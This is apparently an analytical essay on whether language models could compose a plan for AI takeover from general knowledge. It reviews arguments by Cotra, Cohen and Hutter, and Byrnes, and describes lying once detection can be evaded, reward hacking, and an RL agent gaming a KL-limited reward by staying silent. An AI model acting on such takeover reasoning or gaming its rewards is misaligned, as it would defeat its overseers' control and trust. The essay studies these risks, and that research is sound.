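# Can language models compose a takeover plan from general knowledge of strategy, logistics and negotiation?

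## What is being asked, and the terms needed

A large language model is a computer program that learns to predict the next word from a very large amount of mostly human writing. These models now answer questions, write software and carry out tasks with many steps, and AI safety researchers worry that one might someday act against the people in charge of it. The most serious form of this worry is a takeover, in which an AI system gains control over human institutions and people cannot take it back. A takeover plan is a plan for doing this. The question is whether a model could compose a competent one after reading a great deal about strategy, logistics and negotiation, but no true account of anyone taking control of the world. Whether a model would ever want such control is a separate question.

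One argument for doubting that language models can compose a takeover plan starts from what human writing contains. Novels, court transcripts, memoirs and sales manuals are full of deception. Successful seizures of great power are rare, and there is no example of a complete one, because no human has ever gained total control over humanity, as Cohen and Hutter point out in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025). If a model's abilities roughly follow how often text displays them, models should learn to deceive early in the technology's development and to take over only late. That would be somewhat reassuring, because people would catch models lying, and lying badly, well before any model could take over.

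The claim about deception has some support. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a paper on how people might lose control of AI, predicts that an AI trained on human text will absorb malicious behaviour and the full range of human goals, including power-seeking, along with language and reasoning. However, *Emergent deception and emergent optimization*, an essay from the early days of chatbots, finds plenty of mild deception in such text, such as flattery, but comparatively little on how to fool somebody outright, which requires reasoning about what the victim knows and which sources they will check.

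The same essay explains why serious deception might appear late and suddenly. Suppose human graders give a good honest answer 6 points out of 7, an undetected lie 6.5 and a detected lie 1. If the chance of escaping detection is *p*, lying earns an average of 6.5*p* + (1 − *p*) points, which exceeds 6 only when *p* is above 10/11, or about 91 per cent. A model trained on those scores would rarely lie until it could escape detection that often. So "early" may be wrong for serious deception, however common lying is in the training text.

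The main objection to the claim about takeover is that a model may not need an example of a whole plan if it has the parts. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI safety, lists several abilities that a highly capable AI might have, including the ability to chain the others together and use many at once. That passage is about a superintelligence and takes the chaining for granted, but it is in doubt whether language models can do it.

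Disaster relief is a harmless case that illustrates the recombination objection. Suppose a river floods a city, and somebody has to get water, food and medicine to half a million people for three weeks. The work needs transport, bargaining with suppliers who know how desperate the city is, and public authority to close roads and decide which district comes first. A clever person could probably write a passable relief plan using a library that had haulage manuals, purchasing textbooks and municipal law but no accounts of disaster relief. The recombination objection rests on a similar guess, that a language model could write a takeover plan from general knowledge without having read any accounts of takeovers.

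### How models learn

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a very large body of mostly human text. Given half a recipe, the model assigns a probability to every word that might come next, and training adjusts the model to make the word the cook actually wrote more likely. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study of how writing about AI affects the models that learn from it, notes that this stage typically uses most of the computing power and most of the data. *Emergent deception and emergent optimization* argues that next-word prediction can teach planning, because people write with plans in mind and write about people who have plans. To predict the next chapter of a novel, for example, it helps to work out what the characters will do to get what they want.

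In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes later, the model attempts tasks, and training adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. For example, a model might draft a hundred delivery schedules for a bakery while a program measures how late the bread arrives under each one. Training then makes schedules like the punctual ones more likely. Nobody has to show the model a good schedule, so it can find one that no baker ever used. This gives it a second route to an unfamiliar plan. *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* presents a thought experiment in which a model named Alex is trained on a wide variety of tasks. It makes the fairly natural assumption that Alex develops a broad understanding of the world that it can apply to novel problems.

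An imitation learner, by contrast, is trained only to reproduce what humans write or do. If it learns from the games of ordinary chess-club members, it should play like an ordinary club member, blunders included. A language model fresh from pretraining comes close to this description, but one that has been through heavy RL does not. The essay *GPTs are predictors not imitators* disputes the label even for the fresh model, arguing that predicting human text is harder than being a human. The author of a detective story chooses the murderer, while a predictor has to work out who it is. One reply is that human brains also devote some effort to minimising prediction error, so the two tasks are less different than they look. Either way, training on human text does not by itself prove that a model cannot exceed human performance.

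### What it means to combine

An atomic skill is one of the separately learned abilities that a larger task draws on, such as reading a road map or making a counter-offer. *Towards Compositional Generalization of LLMs via Skill Taxonomy Guided Data Synthesis* (2026) represents a task as a set of *k* such skills and uses *k* to measure how complex the combination is. This count leaves out how the output of one skill feeds another, which matters for planning. The number of open roads into the flooded city limits the number of lorries, the lorries limit how much food is worth buying, and the quantity affects the price a supplier will accept, so an error in counting the roads carries through to all the later steps.

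Compositional generalization means succeeding at combinations of known skills that did not appear together in training. *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (Lake and Baroni, 2023) gives the example of a child who learns what "skip" means and then understands "skip backwards" without being taught it. People are good at this but still make mistakes, so it would be odd to require perfection from a model. Lake and Baroni taught 25 adults an invented language through 14 example instructions, then tested them on 10 new ones. The adults' answers were exactly right 80.7 per cent of the time overall, and 72.5 per cent of the time when the answer had to be longer than any in the examples.

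Composing a plan requires combining facts as well as skills. In out-of-context reasoning, a model uses facts learned in training, and absent from the prompt, to draw a conclusion that no training document states. Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs*, gives the example of asking a model who won the Nobel Prize for literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. Many documents give Swift's birth year as 1989, and many others name Camilo José Cela as the 1989 laureate, but probably none connects the two. If a model answers "Cela" without writing out any steps, it has presumably combined the two facts internally. It might instead have memorised the answer, and Evans admits that researchers often cannot be sure.

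This kind of reasoning, done inside the network without writing out intermediate steps, is called latent reasoning. If the model writes that Swift was born in 1989 before naming the laureate, it is using written reasoning, which researchers also call chain of thought. Evans classes this as in-context reasoning because the intermediate step is now in the text the model reads. Similarly, some chess networks propose a move instantly, while other chess programs search a tree of possible continuations before moving.

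A model can combine silent and written reasoning. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) points out that a model able to take two silent steps for every written step could in principle reason twice as deep as a model that takes one, over the same length of written work. For a relief plan with hundreds of dependencies, most of the reasoning would still have to be written. An overseer can read that writing, which is somewhat reassuring as long as it matches what the model actually computed.

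### Three ways in which a plan can be new

"No text describes a takeover" can mean that no text describes this combination of skills, that none describes this goal, or that none describes this kind of actor. These meanings are easy to confuse, and evidence about one is weak evidence about the others.

New combinations are the most common kind of novelty. *Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) presents a test built around them. In a typical item, the model must write two sentences about sewing that contain a metaphor, a red herring and an instance of modus ponens (if P then Q; P; therefore Q). The number of possible requests like this soon exceeds what any library could cover, since a list of 1,000 skills yields more than ten billion different sets of four. The list that Yu and colleagues used had only 101 skills, but that still allows about 79 million sets of five, and pairing each set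 with one of 100 topics brings the total to nearly eight billion. Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* that even a training set of reasonable size will omit many of the combinations, so a model that handles the omitted ones must be generalizing. Almost any long and specific document has some novelty by this standard.

Planning for a new goal is a bigger step. Real cities have flooded, and officials have written reports on what went wrong, so the thought experiment had to remove those reports from the library. No such reports exist for world takeover. Models are also trained on novels and essays that imagine AI systems seizing power, but the plans in them only had to convince readers, and the texts give no evidence of which plans would have worked. The closest real records are of coups and conquests, which took over a country or an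 empire at most.

Everyone who has ever seized power was a person or a group of people, whereas an AI system is software. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* observes that it could run as many copies of itself as the available computers allow. If a thousand identical coordinators who never sleep ran the flood office, much of what management books teach about recruiting deputies, resting shifts and calming rivalries would no longer apply. But the coordinators may share a blind spot, and a power cut would stop them all. A plan based on a human organisation chart would therefore not suit them. A model could draw on the large amount of human writing about computers and about copying, but it would have no record of how these work together at that scale.

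### Four achievements

People who say that a model "could plan a takeover" may mean any of four things: that it knows the parts, can choose which parts matter, can join them into a plan, or can carry the plan out.

Knowing the parts is the easiest requirement for a system that has read so much, but the system can only recombine what it knows. If the relief effort needs a way to purify floodwater and the library has nothing on chemistry or filtration, skill at organising lorries will not provide one. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) separates tasks that only recombine known skills from tasks that also require new operations, and found that practice on basic skills transferred weakly to the second kind. Nobody can say with confidence whether a takeover would require new operations.

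Choosing which skills and facts to use is harder to observe, because test prompts tend to specify them. A Skill-Mix prompt, for example, names the skills that the answer must show. An official managing a flood has no such list, and may know a great deal about the city but overlook the fact that decides the outcome, such as that the chemicals for the waterworks arrive on a railway line now under water.

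Joining is planning in the ordinary sense. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes planning as reasoning about which sequence of actions will be most successful, and adds that an agent need not find the best plan, since several will usually be good enough. That makes relief work easier to plan. It may help less with takeover, because people who noticed a half-successful attempt would try to stop the rest, whereas the river does not react to the relief plan.

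Carrying out a plan depends on what the planner is able to do. The same paper uses "affordances" for the actions open to an agent, and gives the example of a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be highly intelligent but unable to act on anything. Similarly, a model with a good relief plan can't get food to anyone if it has no way to telephone a supplier. Carrying out a plan also means dealing with unforeseen problems, such as a bridge failing on the second day or a supplier breaking a promise, and the coordinator then has to replan with less time and money. A model might therefore write an impressive plan but fail to carry it out, or make up for a mediocre plan by adapting well.

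Both sides can agree that models know most of the parts of a takeover plan, and that no record shows the whole. They disagree about the middle two achievements, choosing the parts and joining them. If these are general abilities, which a model can pick up from ordinary tasks and apply to an unfamiliar goal, the missing record protects people very little. The missing record matters a great deal if a model has to practise each kind of whole plan, with feedback on whether it worked, because nobody can practise taking over the world and be scored on it. Five questions allow this disagreement to be tested against evidence. Do models combine skills in ways that no training text shows? Can they connect facts learned from separate documents? Do models that learn the parts of a task also learn to do the whole task? How much can models learn about winning and keeping power from business, military and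 political writing? And how well do they do when a single task requires strategy, logistics and negotiation to work together?

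## The case that general knowledge is enough

The argument that a model needs no record of a takeover in order to plan one runs through several essays and interviews. Its shortest version has three premises:

1. The parts of a takeover plan are in human text.
2. A model that predicts a great deal of text accurately has to learn general skills, because it cannot memorise every passage.
3. General skills also work for goals that no text describes.

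If these hold, a capable enough model could plan for a goal it never read about, after no training except reading. Ajeya Cotra (2022), in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, the essay that contains the Alex thought experiment, makes a different argument. In it, reading supplies the parts and RL teaches the model to join them. Her argument also needs the parts to be in the text, and it adds two premises:

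4. RL on long and varied tasks teaches a model to plan for goals outside those tasks.
5. Companies will train models this way, because planning is valuable in ordinary work.

Training for science, software and business would then produce competence at takeover as a by-product. This practice argument could succeed even if the reading argument failed, because it does not depend on prediction alone producing a planner.

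### The parts are in the text

The flood office would have to hire a haulier, a buyer and a lawyer, whereas a language model has been trained on writing from all three professions. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), Abreu, Zhang and colleagues call it "skill selection" when a model answers each question as the right specialist would. They made up facts about fictional people and places, and simulated experts who each knew a small share of those facts and held false beliefs about the rest. Then they trained GPT-2, a small language model, on what the experts wrote. Even when each expert knew only one fact in a hundred, the model got nearly all the facts right, as long as there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about what they knew.

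That proviso probably holds for haulage, since few people write haulage manuals without knowing the trade. It is less likely to hold for seizing power, where much of the writing is fiction and people who have overthrown a government have reasons to lie about how they did it. But the premise only requires general knowledge of strategy, logistics and negotiation, and people who know those subjects do tend to publish.

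The premise that general knowledge is enough would be false if planning depended on know-how that nobody writes down. A researcher could test this in a harmless field by giving a model every published manual on disaster relief and comparing its decisions with those of experienced coordinators. If the model kept failing at the same points, and the coordinators could only say that they had learned to handle them on the job, the manuals would be missing some of what the work requires.

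### What prediction rewards

Cotra argues that training a model to predict many kinds of text very accurately should give it general skills. A model that only has to be fairly good at many kinds can rely on crude statistics about language, and one that has to be very good at a single narrow kind, such as New York Times wedding announcements, can memorise them. When training demands high accuracy on many kinds at once, crude statistics are too weak and there is too much to memorise. The efficient solution is to learn principles that apply across genres, such as how cause and effect work and what people are likely to want.

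*How much do language models memorize?* (2025) reports how much data hundreds of models could memorise. The models had up to 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Those of the GPT type could store about 3.6 bits per parameter, or some 675 megabytes for the largest. They memorised their training data until they reached this limit. When the data exceeded it, memorisation fell and the models began to generalise. So the pressure that Cotra describes seems to be real, though the result doesn't show which skills a model learns under it.

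In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) took five million documents from the pretraining data of two Cohere models and estimated how much each document had raised or lowered the probability of the models' answers to 80 questions. Half the questions asked for facts, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and half for simple mathematics, such as the slope of a line.

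The 500 most influential documents included the answer for 55 per cent of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30 per cent with the larger. They almost never included the answers to the mathematical questions, even when those answers were elsewhere in the sample. Documents that helped with one slope problem tended to help with others, and many showed how to do the calculation in a formula or in computer code. The models seemed to have learned a method from many examples and applied it to new numbers.

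If each mathematical answer had depended on a few documents containing that answer, the models would have been looking answers up, which would have counted heavily against the premise. The same analysis could be extended from slope calculations to a model's relief plan. If it traced the plan to a handful of old relief plans, that would weaken the reading argument much more than any result about arithmetic. So far, the evidence covers methods that carry over between problems of one type, and Ruis and colleagues leave open whether models learn anything that carries over between types.

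### Whether a predictor can exceed its sources

No human has ever written a takeover plan that worked, so a model that matched human planners might not be good enough. The reading argument therefore needs a reason to think that a model trained to predict text can become more capable than the people who wrote it.

*Aren't AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence, gives the example of a doctor writing up a case. The doctor writes that the patient became confused and began to tremble on the third day, then records whether the ammonia in the blood was "elevated" or "normal", copying the word from a laboratory result. A model predicting that word has no laboratory result and has to work it out from the symptoms. If it gives "elevated" a probability of 70 per cent and "normal" 20 per cent,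 and the true word is "normal", training slightly weakens whatever in the model favoured "elevated". After enough cases, the model may diagnose better than many of the doctors whose notes it read.

*Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* generalizes the point by noting that people type the text, but the rest of the world affects what they type. The internet contains records of games between chess programs that no human can beat, and a model could predict the moves better if it played chess at that level. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, went further in a 2023 interview with Patel. He suggested asking a good enough predictor what a person of great insight and ability would do. Even if no such person exists, the model might work out the answer from what it had learned about ordinary people. He thought this would work to a decent degree, though not indefinitely.

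These arguments concern what the task rewards, which a model may never learn. One critic of *GPTs are predictors not imitators* points out that some people try very hard to predict lottery numbers, but their effort doesn't show that they can. A model has limited computing power and will use it where prediction takes little of it. Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment, agreed in a comment on the same essay that a predictor should become much smarter than a human in the limit, but added that the training objective alone does not determine how it does its most useful thinking. The essay on GPT-N has the same limitation, since its claim is only that human authorship doesn't set a ceiling. Yudkowsky and Soares say they do not know whether language models in particular will get far enough to automate science.

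In experiments, models have exceeded their sources. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained a model on records of chess games and found that it could sometimes outplay everyone in them. Abreu and colleagues describe one such model that learned from players rated about 1,000 and reached about 1,500. Under the standard rating formula, a player with that 500-point advantage should score roughly 95 per cent of the available points in games against the weaker players. The gain comes from something like a vote, because weak players blunder in different ways and the move most of them would choose is often better than any one player's move. In Abreu and colleagues' fictional world, a model trained on 100 experts who were each right about only a fifth of the facts was right about more than four fifths.

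A model can exceed its sources by taking a vote among them only when many people have attempted the same problem. There are millions of recorded chess games but no recorded attempts at world takeover with a known good outcome, so voting could improve parts of a plan but is unlikely to improve the plan as a whole.

A neuroscience study is more relevant to the argument. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, took summaries of recent experiments and wrote a second version of each with a different but plausible result. Models and human experts then had to pick the real one. The 15 models averaged 81.4 per cent and the 171 experts 63.4 per cent, where guessing would give 50. The models did much worse when they saw only the sentences that differed, so they were also using the background and methods. The researchers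 found no sign that the models had memorised the papers. Models that had only been pretrained also did better than versions trained further for conversation, which is consistent with the claim that the ability came from reading. Still, choosing between two finished results is much easier than designing the experiment, and the models had read a great many earlier experiments of the same kind.

If models trained on more and better text stopped improving once they matched the best human contributors, and this happened in many fields, it would be hard to keep believing that learning to predict text can make models better than those contributors. The neuroscience result is evidence against such a ceiling, at least for judging outcomes.

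### From familiar goals to new ones

The argument depends mostly on the premise that general skills apply to new goals. Cotra supports it by observing that even the language models of 2022 responded fairly sensibly to instructions and situations they had not seen before. A principle is useful beyond the examples it was learned from. For example, someone who has learned from ordinary markets that scarcity raises prices can apply this to bottled water in a flooded city. Arora and Goyal's mathematical theory of how skills combine as models grow also favours the premise.

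Abreu and colleagues ran a small test of a related ability, which they call skill generalization. They asked their model questions that no single expert in the fictional world could answer, because one expert knew the first half of the answer and another knew the second. The model scored 34 per cent, against 20 per cent for a baseline that guessed from simple patterns. When it could write out the intermediate step, it scored more than 60 per cent. Its training data included up to 80,000 examples in which a single expert joined two facts, and its score rose steadily with the number of examples. This mildly supports the practice argument, since more examples of joined facts made the model better at joining them, but it gives less support to the view that a model that knows the separate facts can join them without such practice.

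The taxonomy also leaves out skill discovery, the invention of an ability that none of the sources had, which a takeover might require. A defender of the premise can answer that powerful new concepts are rare in practical life and spread slowly, so most successful strategists have made skilled use of old ones. If so, a planner might achieve a lot with what is already in books.

Researchers could try to refute the premise with pairs of planning problems that have the same number of steps and require the same component skills, where one problem has a familiar goal and the other an invented one. If models that could handle each component separately did well on the familiar problem but badly on the invented one, and larger models showed the same gap, their planning would depend on having read about similar plans. The lack of any recorded takeover would then be a serious obstacle.

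### Planning as a by-product of ordinary work

Cotra imagines a company that wants to train a model, Alex, to do everything a scientist can do at a computer. Alex first learns to predict text and video, then to imitate what a person would do at the keyboard. After that, it practises through reinforcement learning on mathematics puzzles, strategy games, software and questions from the public. It also gives business advice, which is scored partly on how sensible it sounds and partly on what happens when people follow it.

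None of these exercises is about taking power. But Cotra expects the company to include many that require long-range planning and unexpected solutions, because research needs both and the company would be dissatisfied with a model that lacked them. She expects the trained model to plan competently across about as wide a range of subjects as humans do. If she is right, there is no obvious reason that range would exclude takeover.

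This reasoning depends on the variety of the training tasks. Cotra notes that the systems that mastered the video games Dota and StarCraft by RL arguably memorised long sequences of moves, having played far more games than any human could. Practice on a single game seems to have made them good only at that game. She suggests that practice on hundreds of different tasks could give Alex, her hypothetical model, a general ability to plan, much as reading many genres gave language models a general ability with language.

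Cotra assumes that this kind of training will keep working as models and tasks grow, which the essay calls plausible but does not defend. Much of Alex's planning ability follows from that assumption, since a model that can do frontier research on its own must be able to plan. The essay therefore explains well why a model successfully trained this way would be able to plan, but gives less reason to expect the training to succeed.

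AI companies have since adopted much of the training she described. For *An FAQ on Reinforcement Learning Environments*, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI companies and their suppliers about RL environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model attempts tasks and a grader scores them. The first environments covered mathematics and coding. Office work is now a major area of growth, and models learn to file reports, handle spreadsheets and navigate sales software. Barber and Denain call these environments central to how the leading companies train their models, and cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than a billion dollars on them within a year. In November 2025, Sutskever told Patel in their second interview that every company had teams producing new environments. He had also gathered from Twitter posts that companies now used more computing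 power for RL than for pretraining.

The companies have the motives that Cotra predicted, so the premise that they would train models this way looks sound. Those motives could still fail to produce a general planner. Cotra mentions Eric Drexler's proposal for many specialised systems, none of which can plan well alone outside a narrow field. If such systems did the valuable work more cheaply, companies would have little reason to train one general planner.

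Barber and Denain's interviewees also worry about reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task properly. A model that finds a loophole nobody showed it has, in a sense, made a creative plan, which supports the case that general knowledge is enough. But the loophole also lets it score well without learning logistics, which weakens that case.

Whether practice on varied tasks teaches planning in general is much less settled. In the same interview, Sutskever said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best in the world with another who practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. He thought models were like the first student, but even more so. *Large language models are general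 but not that general* makes a similar point, that developers build many environments to teach a narrow set of tasks such as using a web browser, while people learn a wider range from far less practice.

That counts against Cotra's argument but does not defeat it. Sutskever's remark is a year old, and an inefficient learner may still acquire a general skill if it gets enough exercises. Companies can keep buying exercises, but none of them can be a real takeover, so the argument depends on how far practice carries over to kinds of task that training left out. Experiments on RL and composition test this on a small scale. The argument would be weaker if, as companies added environments, models improved only at the kinds of long task they had practised.

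### Superintelligence and lesser systems

AISafety.info makes the boldest claim on this side, about a superintelligence that chains together abilities such as making money, superhuman persuasion, breaking into computers and inventing technology. The site compares humans with chimpanzees, which are stronger than we are but would still lose a war against us.

The site also uses an analogy with chess. An ordinary player facing Magnus Carlsen, for many years the best in the world, can be confident of losing without knowing which moves Carlsen will use to win. Anyone who could reliably predict those moves would be as good as he is. By the same reasoning, our inability to describe a successful takeover plan is poor evidence that a superintelligence could not find one. The site adds that this holds only when there is a large and complex space of strategies to search, a condition the real world easily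 meets. In noughts and crosses, by contrast, skill beyond a certain point is useless because any careful child can force a draw.

*To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* points out that AlphaZero, a chess program that easily beats grandmasters, is superhuman only in fair games, where both sides start with equal pieces. It puts the program's rating at about 3,500 and the value of a pawn at about 200 rating points. At that rate, a grandmaster rated 2,800 would be an even match for AlphaZero with a head start of three or four pawns. An AI system would begin with no army, no legal standing and perhaps no money, and nobody knows how much smarter than humans it would have to be to make up for that.

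None of this tells us much about models like today's. The chess analogy assumes a player far better than we are, but it is an open question whether a language model can play the whole game at all. Cotra's claim is more modest in one respect, because Alex has the skills of a human scientist and gets much of its power from speed and from running in many copies. *AI could defeat all of us combined* likewise argues that "merely human-level" systems could win if they came to rival humanity in numbers and resources. On that view, the plan would only have to be about as good as one that capable people could write, and researchers can test whether a model meets that standard.

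## The case that it is not enough

Some people think a system that imitates humans will do only what humans do, and no human has taken over the world. Others think language models cannot keep learning and so cannot work out anything far beyond what people already know. Still others think the plan hardly matters, because taking power depends on money, access, time and how hard other people resist.

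### Imitating people who have never taken over

Cohen and Hutter assume that an advanced imitation learner will probably imitate humans well. They point out that no human has ever controlled all of humanity, and that very few people who gained such control would then accept human extinction. A system that took control and let everyone die would therefore be a terrible imitation of a person, and easy to distinguish from one.

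The conclusion is narrower than the paper's title suggests, since it applies only to pure imitation learners. The outcome it calls very unlikely is that a system takes enough control to leave everyone defenceless and then causes or allows human extinction. A system that took control but kept people alive would be a poor imitation only in the first respect, so the argument against that outcome is weaker.

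Nobody has taken over the world, and if that is because nobody had the ability, a model that faithfully imitates humans should lack the ability too. The record may be poor evidence of what a person would do with much greater abilities, since plenty of people have wanted more power than they got. One reply is that most people given ten million dollars would invest it rather than gamble it on becoming a million times richer.

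Cohen and Hutter make a similar point about fiction. The writer Gwern Branwen imagined a model that comes to believe it is inside the origin story of a superintelligence, and then does what it expects the story to say next. Cohen and Hutter reply that the story's human author doesn't know how to take over the world and can only describe the strategy at a high level. The plan would not work if the author's computer were connected to the internet, and a system imitating the author would do no better.

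David Krueger, an AI researcher, suggested how a model trained to imitate people could end up planning better than they do. "Achieve this goal in the best way" is often a simpler rule than "achieve this goal as a human would". If some human actions fit both rules, a learner that prefers simple explanations might pick the first. Cohen and Hutter answer that the rule has to fit all the data. Most of the data show ordinary human planning, so a model that switched to perfect planning in a few special contexts would be more complicated overall.

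That answer is convincing as a reply to worries about perfect planning, but less convincing for planning that is only somewhat better than human. The chess model that outplayed everyone in its training records learned by imitation, and a model that planned like a careful committee would still look human.

Most of the six arguments that Cohen and Hutter rebut involve some part of the imitator acquiring its own goal and taking control of the rest. Eliezer Yudkowsky, for example, pointed out that a system able to simulate a human reasoning from ends to means must contain that ability somewhere. Cohen and Hutter reply that the imitator needs only ordinary human reasoning, which is "a bit lazy" but fairly good. They add that such a component needs a goal, a list of possible actions and a model of their effects, and then returns a plan. If the plan is to get computers built by sending emails and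 spending money from a bank account, none will be built until somebody sends the emails.

This is a decent reason to think that a pure imitator would not take over on its own initiative. It is a much weaker reason to think that the imitator could not write a takeover plan, because a user who asks for one supplies the goal and can act on the answer. The paper supports only the claim that such a plan would be about as good as a human's.

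### Whether RL keeps a model close to human behaviour

The best reply to Cohen and Hutter is that AI companies no longer train models only to imitate humans. Cohen and Hutter agree that this matters. They contrast imitators with RL agents that plan over the long term and are trained "to be as competent as possible, not as human-like as possible", and they want regulators to restrict the spread of these agents. Their argument therefore does not cover today's leading language models.

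Developers often start RL from a pretrained model, called the base model, and penalise the new model for moving too far from it. A defender might argue that if the base model imitates humans, a new model kept close to it may still behave like a human.

The usual measure of the distance between a base model β and a model π produced by RL is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(π(*a*)/β(*a*)) over the actions *a* that π takes. If the base model gives a certain reply one time in a thousand and the new model always gives it, the divergence is the natural logarithm of 1,000, or about 6.9 nats. If the base model never gave that reply, the divergence would be infinite. A limit on the divergence therefore guarantees that anything impossible for the base model stays impossible after RL.

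That is less reassuring because the base model can give some probability to things humans would never do. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) explains that in an unfamiliar situation, even a good predictor has too little evidence to rule out many actions. It might give a one-in-a-million chance to something no person would ever do and still be an excellent predictor of people. An RL agent could then do that thing every time with a KL divergence from the base model of about 14 nats.

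They prove a more general version for an idealised predictor that considers every hypothesis a computer program can express, halving a program's weight for each extra bit of length. Suppose the predictor has read the records of many flood officials, none of whom ever saw a dam fail. One hypothesis is that officials always behave as they have so far. Another is that they behave this way until a dam fails, and then do whatever maximises a certain score. Both hypotheses fit the records equally well.

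The second hypothesis needs a longer program, because it has to specify the dam failure, the score, how high a score to aim for and a search for actions that achieve it. If this takes 20 extra bits, the predictor gives it about a millionth of the weight of the first. An RL agent can wait for a dam to fail and then act on the second hypothesis. The switch incurs a penalty of roughly 14 nats, however long the agent maximises the score afterwards.

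More human data helps surprisingly little. Once the records include dam failures, the agent has to wait for some other new event, and the simplest one left takes a few more bits to describe. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. To illustrate this slow growth, they compare the simplest unprecedented event in your life last month with the simplest one in your second month of life. Developers of self-driving cars have a similar problem, since new road conditions keep turning up despite enormous datasets.

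They also ran an experiment in which an RL agent played a teacher and Mixtral, an openly available language model, played the student. The agent earned more reward when the student's replies sounded more positive. A fixed KL budget limited how far the agent could diverge from Mixtral's own behaviour over the whole conversation. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the scoring program rated silence as neutral, worth half the maximum reward. The agent used much of its budget early in the conversation, and staying silent after that used very little more.

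With a budget of 10 nats, the agent moved towards the same behaviour with moderate success. Another language model, comparing transcripts, preferred the original Mixtral teacher to the 10-nat agent about 85 per cent of the time and to the 20-nat agent 89 per cent of the time. A budget of 10 nats is enough to make a behaviour certain if the base model gives that behaviour a one in 22,000 chance. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps responding with silence, so the agent had probably moved further from real teachers than from Mixtral's prediction of them.

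The result undermines the attempt to rescue the imitation argument, but it does not show that RL produces good planners. The theorem proves that a high-scoring way of behaving exists within the limit, but its proof finds one through an exhaustive search that no real system could carry out. The agent in the experiment learned to stay silent, which is a very simple strategy. Cohen and colleagues say that current systems are too weak to fully show the failure they predict.

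They also propose a base model that would make the absence of takeovers from the human record a real protection. It would keep a set of plausible hypotheses about how humans behave and give each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If the true hypothesis is in the set and humans would never do something, the base model gives it zero probability, and so must any agent with a finite KL budget. When the hypotheses disagree, the system sometimes has to stop and ask a person for help. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version, and an agent kept this close to human behaviour might lose some of its superhuman ability.

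### Models that stop learning

Steven Byrnes gives a different reason for doubt in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026). He thinks language models have a decent understanding of everything people have written down, but lack the human ability to keep learning, building each new idea on the last.

He imagines sealing a country's worth of human geniuses in a data centre for the equivalent of 100 years, with a virtual world to live in and no outside contact. By the end, they would have developed entirely new sciences and schools of philosophy. He doubts that a population of language models could do the same. People's brains change as they learn, whereas a language model's parameters normally stay fixed after training and only the text it is processing changes.

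Byrnes thinks that a real network can't pick up the process of learning by imitating it. He considers a model that watches a game-playing program improve at the Atari game Breakout, from random moves to expert play, over a million rounds. The program improves by changing its parameters based on the results of its moves. The imitator would have to reproduce the effect of all those changes without changing any parameters of its own. Byrnes thinks that an ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could do this, because it could consider every possible learning algorithm.

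Byrnes makes the same point about Joe, who spends a month studying category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics. A language model can imitate Joe as he was before or after that month, but Byrnes claims it can't imitate the learning in between, at least not well enough to spend years building a field that is missing from its training data.

One possible test is to train a model on text with all linear algebra (the mathematics of vectors and matrices) removed, then give it several textbooks on the subject and ask hard questions that the books don't answer. Byrnes predicts that it would fail. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices. The network has a fixed number of layers to work through this chain for each word it produces, and at the next word it has to start again from the same unfamiliar text. A student with the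 same books would need weeks or months, but would gradually come to understand pages that made no sense at first.

Nobody had run this experiment when Byrnes proposed it. He offered some indirect evidence, including the billions of dollars a year that companies spend on training data and the trouble models have with unusual private software. He also said that mathematicians seemed to agree that models had not produced useful new concepts. AI systems have since solved several famous open problems in mathematics, which is further evidence against his view, though a proof does not always need a new concept.

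A commenter on the essay replied that a model can write notes to itself. If its later layers work out what a matrix does, it can write a clear explanation that its early layers read at the next step and build on, so the chain of reasoning can be much longer than the number of layers. RL could teach the model to write explanations that suit it and to notice when one has failed. Byrnes answered that if no textbook could explain eigenvectors to the model in one pass, adding the model's own notes to the textbook would not help. The commenter conceded that current models are bad at this kind of learning but still found it plausible that later ones would manage.

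It may also be possible to update the parameters. Another commenter pointed to work by the company Sakana, which trained one network to produce small parameter changes for another directly from a document. Byrnes did not consider this the open-ended learning he meant. He expects somebody to invent a system capable of such learning, and argues only that imitation won't produce it. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports more optimism at Anthropic, where chief executive Dario Amodei said there was some evidence that continual learning was easier than it seemed, and researcher Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

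### A new field or a new combination

Even if Byrnes is right, a takeover plan may not need the ability he thinks models lack. One commenter objected that, ten years ago, the same reasoning would have seemed to show that no model could do eight hours of expert programming, because a person learns a good deal in eight hours with unfamiliar code. Byrnes replied that a person who had read two billion lines of code, by his estimate a century of reading day and night, could do the work without learning anything new. He said people can combine things they already know in new ways without further learning, as when they picture a fluffy pink microphone falling from a helicopter into a stadium full of rabbits.

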